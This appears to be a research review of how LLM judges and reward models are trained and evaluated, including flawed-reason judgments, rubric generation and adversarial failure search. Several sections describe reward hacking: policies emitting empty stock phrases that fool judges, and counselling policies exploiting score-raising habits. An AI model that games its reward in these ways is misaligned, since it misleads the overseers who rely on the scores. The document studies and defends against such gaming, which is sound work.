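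*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges choose the right response for flawed reasons. The study used HelpSteer3, whose annotators explain their choices, and had a language model compare each judge's main criticisms with the annotators'. When the judges chose correctly, their reasons were flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, the same models very rarely reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, because a correct number is much harder to guess than the better of two responses.

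These percentages may be too high, because a judge can make a valid point that the annotators left out. But some cases are clear, such as one in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where the request was for advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right response. o3 found three of the annotators' four reasons, including that the other response was too long. o3-mini found none of them. It praised the better response for its emoji and for labelling its advertisements as under 100 characters, without checking their length.

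Training on final choices can make the reasons worse. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning with two different rewards and tested it on HelpSteer3:

| Reward | Accuracy | Right choices with unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| For the right choice | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| For the right choice with sound reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% |

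Rewarding only the choice improved accuracy but made the reasons less sound. One exception was a model with 8 billion parameters, whose share of unsound reasons on this test fell slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%. Stronger models had much lower rates, such as 11.7% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with reasoning. Lucky guesses are therefore mainly a problem for the small judges that developers often train.

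### Rewarding sound reasons

The remedy in Wang, Wang and colleagues' study is a bonus for reasons that match a person's. A wrong choice earns 0, a right choice earns 1, and a right choice with matching reasons earns an additional bonus of up to 1. To decide whether reasons match, a language model extracts the main points from both critiques and calculates

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the judge's points that the person also made, and R is the share of the person's points that the judge made. The judge earns the bonus if F1 exceeds 0.5. If a judge makes four points, the person made three, and two match, then P is 0.5, R is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57, which is enough. On 49 critiques that the researchers had checked, GPT-5 mini identified sound ones with 86% accuracy by this method, but only 49% when it had no human critique for comparison.

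Most preference datasets have no human critiques. Giving the bonus only where critiques existed worked worse than giving no bonus, which the researchers attribute to inconsistent rewards. They instead trained another model on the pairs with critiques to predict the reward, and used its predictions for the rest. They kept updating this model during training because it became less accurate as the judge's writing changed.

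Adding the bonus to training improved the 7-billion-parameter judge on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 points, and raised its average from 61.6% to 63.4%. Wang, Wang and colleagues report the new average as 64.8%, but that doesn't match their results for the individual benchmarks. The judge also used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

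Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the two rewards, so a right choice gets no reward if none of its reasons match a person's. Their judge scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, about three and seven points higher than a judge trained the same way but rewarded only for its choice. The share of human reasons it found rose from 25% to 37%. The best existing models they tested found only about 40%.

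In October 2026, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, described a way to judge reasons without human explanations. Other models give each verdict three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Soundness:** whether its claims are true and its conclusions follow from them.
- **Coverage:** whether it addresses the important differences between the responses.
- **Decision support:** whether its points are enough to justify the final choice.

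The overall quality of a verdict is the cube root of the product of its three scores. When every sampled verdict on a pair makes the right choice, the best and worst verdicts still become a DPO example if their quality differs by more than 0.25. Previously, such pairs were useless for training.

One example asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 trillion metres. Response A correctly gives 6.62 hours, while Response B contains a conversion error and gives about five minutes. Two verdicts choose Response A. The first identifies the error and has a quality of 0.98. The second calls the five-minute answer factually correct and prefers Response A for its presentation, so the verdict's quality is 0.49. This second verdict serves as the negative even though its choice is right, because its reasons are false.

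Sun and colleagues added about 3,000 such examples to the training data of a judge with 8 billion parameters. They counted a test pair as correct only if the judge chose the right response in both orders. By this measure, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench.

Extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers selected training examples using the ordinary average of the three scores, accuracy on RM-Bench was only 43.0%. A verdict that scores zero for soundness can still average 0.67, but the cube root of the product of its scores is zero. The result also means the method depends heavily on how developers score the reasons.

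Sun and colleagues acknowledge that better written reasons may still not determine the judge's choice. In a related test, they edited responses to change an important fact. Their judge updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases, compared with 64.5% for the untrained model, so its reasons at least depend more on what the responses contain than the untrained model's do.

### Turning the contrast into written criteria

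The difference between a chosen and a rejected response can also supply the criteria for a rubric. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, produce rubrics in four steps:

1. A large language model analyses each response separately on the qualities that matter for the prompt, and quotes the relevant passages.
2. It compares the two analyses and writes a short list of criteria that explain why one response is better.
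3. It judges the pair again using those criteria, and the researchers discard the list if the choice doesn't match the label.
4. A smaller model learns to write such lists for new pairs, which have no labels.

In one example, a user asks for an executive summary of a company. The chosen response is a complete paragraph, and the rejected one is a long report that stops mid-sentence. Without a rubric, the judge picked the report because it was detailed. The generated rubric required a complete summary and ruled out unrequested headings and bullet points, and the judge picked the paragraph when using it.

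Liu, Yang and colleagues trained the rubric writer on 3,000 examples. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter judge, including a comparison in which the large model wrote the training rubrics without first analysing the responses.

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 79.7% | 74.7% | 74.9% | 76.4% |
| Rubrics written in one step | 86.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
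| Rubrics from contrasting analyses | 90.4% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

The judge itself had no further training in the version with contrasting analyses. Training it on another 3,000 examples raised the average to 87.0%, and models with 14 billion parameters reached 88.3%. The rubric writer needed very little data. Training it on 1,000 examples gave an average of 85.6%, and 12,000 gave 86.0%. These example counts don't account for the knowledge that came from the teacher, a model with 235 billion parameters.

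The rubric writer reads both responses before it chooses the criteria, so it does part of the judging. Checking the criteria against the label also has the same weakness as sorting verdicts by their final choice. A rule against bullet points would have selected the right summary by itself, though the more important fault was that the report was incomplete. The same rule could reject a complete, well-organised answer in another pair.

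## Covering the mistakes the judge will meet in use

A judge can rank benchmark pairs well and still accept bad responses from the policy it scores. Its training covers certain kinds of failure and benchmarks often test similar kinds, but optimisation moves the policy towards others. Suppose a judge catches 99% of arithmetic errors but only half of the answers that cite an invented source. If 10% of a policy's responses have arithmetic errors and 1% cite invented sources, the judge wrongly accepts 0.6% of responses. Training the policy with this judge then makes the kinds of response it accepts more common. If arithmetic errors fall to 1% and invented sources rise to 30%, the judge wrongly accepts about 15%.

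The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this change in the responses as a key cause of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving. The density-ratio result implies a similar limit, because the ideal score may not penalise an error that never occurs among the rejected responses. The robot reward models that overrated collisions and spills had also trained on too few real failures.

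### Replies with no content

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case from training a policy on reasoning problems. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and decided whether the response matched the reference. During training, the policy's responses shrank to stock opening phrases of fewer than 30 tokens, with no solution after them, and the judge accepted them.

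The researchers then tried ten replies with no content, including single punctuation marks, on five sets of questions. GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time on average, and the original judge 66.8%. To repair the fault, they changed the training data for a judge:

1. They started with an existing dataset of 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a label of right or wrong.
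2. They picked 20,000 examples at random and had GPT-4o mini write a new step-by-step answer to each question.
3. They kept only the first sentence of each answer, which usually announces the task without starting on it.
4. They labelled these sentences wrong and trained the judge on all 180,000 examples.

None of the added sentences matched the ten test replies. The table gives the false positive rates, and its last column shows the highest rate for any one reply on any set. NaturalReasoning is a set of open-domain questions.

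| Judge | Average over five sets | Average on NaturalReasoning | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, no training as a judge | 12.6% | 15.2% | 31.0% |
| 7 billion, original 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| 7 billion, first sentences added | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| 32 billion, first sentences added | 0.8% | 3.6% | 5.4% |

Training on ordinary right and wrong answers had already removed most of the fault. The added sentences mattered mainly on NaturalReasoning, because the earlier judge accepted an average of 0.1% or less of the empty replies on each of the other four sets. The 32-billion-parameter judge still accepted 3.6% of the empty replies on NaturalReasoning. If an empty reply passes 5% of the time, a policy gains by giving it only on questions where its real attempts pass less often, so the remaining errors are most dangerous on very hard questions.

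Zhao and colleagues found no sign that adding 20,000 negatives made the judge too strict. On 500 responses checked by people, the 7-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the human checkers was 0.90, compared with 0.91 before the repair, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its accuracy on VerifyBench, a test of judges that use reference answers, fell from 95.0% to 94.5%, but rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on the harder version of the test.

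Having the judge reason first was not a reliable alternative. When the untrained 7-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning and took a majority vote over five verdicts, its average false positive rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the prompt cut the original judge's rate on school mathematics problems from 87.6% to zero, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning.

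The repair carried over from full opening sentences to punctuation marks and to words in other languages. That is encouraging, but testing ten fixed replies can't show what a policy would find by searching. Zhao and colleagues suggest that phrases near the end of an answer, such as apparent self-checks, may need similar treatment.

### The policy's own errors

Developers often don't know in advance which failures to add, and a benchmark may not reveal them. For example, Li and colleagues trained two scorers on different caption edits. The scorers tied on one benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucination, meaning descriptions of things not in the image. This gap was an accident of the data, because CLIP, which the researchers used to sort the edits, processes only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and one scorer was trained on edits that came after that point.

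A second test shows how narrow the learned skill can be. Li and colleagues took captions that a policy had written and made a copy of each with one deliberate error. Every scorer they tested ranked the original above its faulty copy at least 93% of the time. But the gap in scores was small compared with the gaps among the policy's 16 real captions for an image, and the scorers could not identify the most truthful of those 16.

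The researchers then trained a new scorer on the policy's own successes and failures. For captions, a program called CHAIR compared the objects mentioned with those in the image. For questions, they checked the policy's answer against the known one. They paired a right output with a wrong one for the same prompt, which gave 3,462 pairs, about 70% of them from questions. The table shows how often the caption chosen from 16 mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, averaged over four tests.

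| How the caption was chosen | Captions mentioning an absent object |
|---|---|
| At random | 39% |
| The policy's default caption, without sampling | 37% |
| By a scorer trained on edits, 8 billion parameters | 40% |
| By the scorer trained on the policy's own errors, 2 billion | 32% |
| Best possible choice | 8% |

The new scorer cut the rate by 5.1 points compared with the default caption (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). When Li and colleagues trained it without one of the two sets of caption prompts, the rate on that set still fell by 4.1 points. The improvement is useful, but most of the possible gain remains. The scorer reached about 22% on the recovery measure, which compares a judge's picks with random and perfect ones.

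Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers about images, was 61.5%, compared with 67.9% for the scorer of the same size trained on edits. It did worse even on the benchmark's hallucination pairs, at 68.8% against 76.9%. Li and colleagues argue that the errors in those pairs, which annotators selected from other models' responses, are closer to edits than to this policy's mistakes.

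Better selection may not always require a lower benchmark score. A 4-billion-parameter scorer trained first on edits and then on 2,400 of the policy's pairs scored 0.690, slightly above the 0.680 it scored after training on edits alone. It may have kept most of what it learned from the edits because 2,400 pairs were too few to fully train a scorer of this size.

CHAIR both labelled the captions and measured the result, so the 5.1-point improvement reflects only fewer mentions of absent objects. The captions could still be wrong in other ways or contain less information. The approach also worked for generated pictures, where an object detector checked whether each picture matched its prompt. A picture chosen at random from 12 passed the check 76.5% of the time. Choosing with a scorer trained on 3,000 pairs of the generator's successes and failures raised this by 5.4 points, though the size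 of the gain is uncertain (confidence interval 0.5 to 10.3 points).

One result is evidence against training a scorer at all. Li and colleagues had two policies answer 500 hard questions about photographs, 16 times each, and compared ways of choosing one answer.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy, 2-billion policy | Accuracy, 8-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.2% | 64.8% |
| The most common answer | 73.6% | 66.8% |
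| Highest likelihood under an untrained 2-billion model | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| Scorer trained on edits, 2 billion | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| Scorer trained on edits, 8 billion | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Best possible choice | 94.0% | 88.4% |

With the larger policy, every scorer did better than choosing the most common answer, because that policy often repeated the same mistake. But the 2-billion-parameter scorer trained on rejected captions beat plain likelihood by only 1.6 points, which could be chance, compared with 11 points on VL-RewardBench. The likelihood came from a model that had been instruction-tuned but not trained as a judge, yet for this use it was about as good as the trained scorer.

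### Searching for failures before the policy finds them

Instead of waiting for a policy to make mistakes, a developer can search for responses that the reward model scores wrongly. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, describe a method called REFORM that uses the reward model to guide this search. To find bad responses with high scores, they first train a policy on preference pairs with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each step, this policy proposes its most probable next tokens, and the search adds the token v that maximises

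r(x, y + v) + α log π⁻(v | x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response so far, y + v is y with the token v added, r is the reward model's score, and π⁻ is the probability under the reversed policy. α controls how strongly the search favours fluent text. A similar search with an ordinary policy looks for good responses with low scores.

REFORM generates new responses from 5% of the training pairs and keeps one only if the reward model ranks it wrongly against the other half of its original pair. A new reward model then trains on the original data plus the corrected pairs, which add about 10% to the data. Pathmanathan and Huang start from the pairs with the lowest loss, citing earlier evidence that these strongly influence what a reward model learns. Low-loss pairs produce the smallest updates, but the new pairs made from them produce much larger ones because the reward model ranks them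 wrongly.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the reward models on responses with added padding, repetition, misspellings or capital letters. Models trained with REFORM lost less accuracy on average than ordinarily trained ones, though they did slightly worse with capital letters. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell with REFORM from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these are net losses of three and nine pairs, which could be due to chance. Another language model rated policies trained with the REFORM reward model about as harmless as those trained with the ordinary one, or slightly more so.

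The evidence is weaker for rejected responses. The search was clearly better than simpler methods, such as random changes, at finding good responses with low scores, but only about as effective at finding bad responses with high scores, which are the ones a policy can exploit. Pathmanathan and Huang also acknowledge that no search of this kind can generate every possible failure.

### When the policy moves on

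*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether covering known failures is enough once a policy is training. The policy wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The reward model had learned from about 30,000 preference pairs based on psychologists' annotations. As training went on, the reward model's scores kept rising, but results on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations, rose and then fell. Some of the policy's new habits were easy to see, such as starting about 60% of replies with "Okay".

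The researchers collected these habits and built about 15,000 new pairs. The chosen reply in each pair had a high score and none of the habits, and the rejected reply had at least one. Retraining the reward model on the old and new pairs barely changed its test accuracy, which was 78.5% before and 78.6% after. When they trained a policy with the new reward model, the MindEval results again rose and then fell, and most of the habits were different from the first time.

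Training on a policy's own errors helped Li and colleagues, who chose among responses from a fixed policy, so the kinds of error were the same in training and in use. The counselling policy, by contrast, kept changing for 200 steps and could develop habits that the new pairs didn't contain. The labels were also weaker, because starting a reply with "Okay" is a fault only when most replies do it, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect that.

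Baldo and colleagues therefore keep the corrections outside the reward model. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and writes at most one new penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller judge checks every response against the current list, and the policy's reward becomes

reward = r(x, y) − λ × (number of penalties that apply)

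with λ set to 0.5. A penalty leaves the list when the policy no longer triggers it. The table shows results on MindEval and on a creative-writing benchmark, which use different scales.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark result | Result at the last step | Average reward-model score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
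| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The penalties improved the benchmark results and lowered the reward-model scores, as one would expect if part of those scores came from bad habits. The method can address a habit only after it appears in the policy's responses, and running the judge on every response takes extra compute.

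Another option is to keep retraining the reward model while the policy trains. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics problems with known answers. At each step, a rule-based checker picks a correct response from the policy, and another language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer. The reward model then updates on the pair with the Bradley–Terry loss.

The policy's own failures are hard to use as rejected responses because the checker doesn't identify them reliably. In a preliminary test, 96% of the responses it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct responses, mainly because it couldn't parse answers in unusual formats. Treating every response it didn't accept as wrong would have mislabelled many pairs. Hong and colleagues report that updating the reward model reduced reward hacking, though one small policy's average accuracy rose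 by only 0.54%.

*CoRe* (2026) applies the same idea to video generation, updating the reward model five to ten times for each update of the generator. With a fixed reward model, generated videos scored increasingly higher than real ones, but with updates the gap stayed near zero. That suggests less exploitation, but we can't tell from the reward model's own scores whether the videos improved. According to the survey of reward hacking, updates are not enough if the policy and the judge converge on a new form of hacking that is harder to notice.

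### Accuracy and usefulness in training

Large differences in judging accuracy seem to matter when the judge trains a policy, but when the difference is small, the more accurate judge can train the worse policy. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the less accurate verdict-only judges usually trained the better story-writing policies. They also compared successive versions of a single reasoning judge, whose accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3% during training. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final one.

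They also compared trained judges with untrained ones of the same size, rating the policies' stories by Elo, a scale based on head-to-head comparisons. With verdict-only judges, the policy that learned from the trained judge peaked at 961, compared with 476 for the policy that learned from the untrained one. With reasoning judges, the policy that learned from the trained judge peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of the policy that learned from the untrained one. Which judge looks better can therefore depend on how long the policy trains.

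A language model with 32 billion parameters supplied these ratings, and it missed some flaws. In one setting, it rated a policy highly even though 94% of the policy's stories had the same opening line. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different language model to compare the best policies, it chose the verdict-only judges' policies on 42 of 80 prompts, close to an even split. Their main finding may therefore depend partly on which model rates the stories.

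Accurate labels for past errors don't guarantee a robust judge either. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained two judges from the same language model on the same mathematical solutions. One learned from labels marking the first wrong step, and the other learned without labels, from the language model's own probabilities that each step was right or wrong. When the judges chose the best of eight answers, accuracy was 60.0% with labels and 60.1% without. But when they were used to train a policy with 7 billion parameters, the run with the labelled judge collapsed in fewer than 50 steps, while the other finished without signs of reward hacking. A different policy exploited both judges, and Gadetsky and colleagues have not fully explained why one lasted longer.

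Checking a judge's reasons as well as its accuracy may better predict the quality of the trained policies. In the experiments by Lai and colleagues, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.37 with policy quality, while a score that also included the soundness of the judge's reasons had a correlation of 0.95. However, the accuracies all lay between about 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation less likely even if accuracy matters.

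Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a theoretical reason why accuracy is a poor guide. In the simplest version of their model, training changes the policy's preference for a response y at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y. An error on a response the policy almost never writes has little effect, but an ordinary accuracy score counts it as much as any other.

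Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and a useless one otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The average reward is 0.16, so the rate is 0.0084 for the excellent answer and 0.102 for the mediocre one, which gains about 12 times as fast. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.01. The excellent answer's rate then rises slightly to 0.0099 and the mediocre one's falls to −0.003, so training no longer favours the mediocre answer.

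Shang and colleagues proved that errors on improbable responses stay harmless for a limited time. For the errors to stay harmless through longer training, those responses must be exponentially rarer at the start. The proof therefore offers little assurance for long runs, in which a policy can reach failures it almost never produced at first. They also designed accuracy measures that weight each error by the harm it could do. These usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy, though the correlation was weak in some cases.
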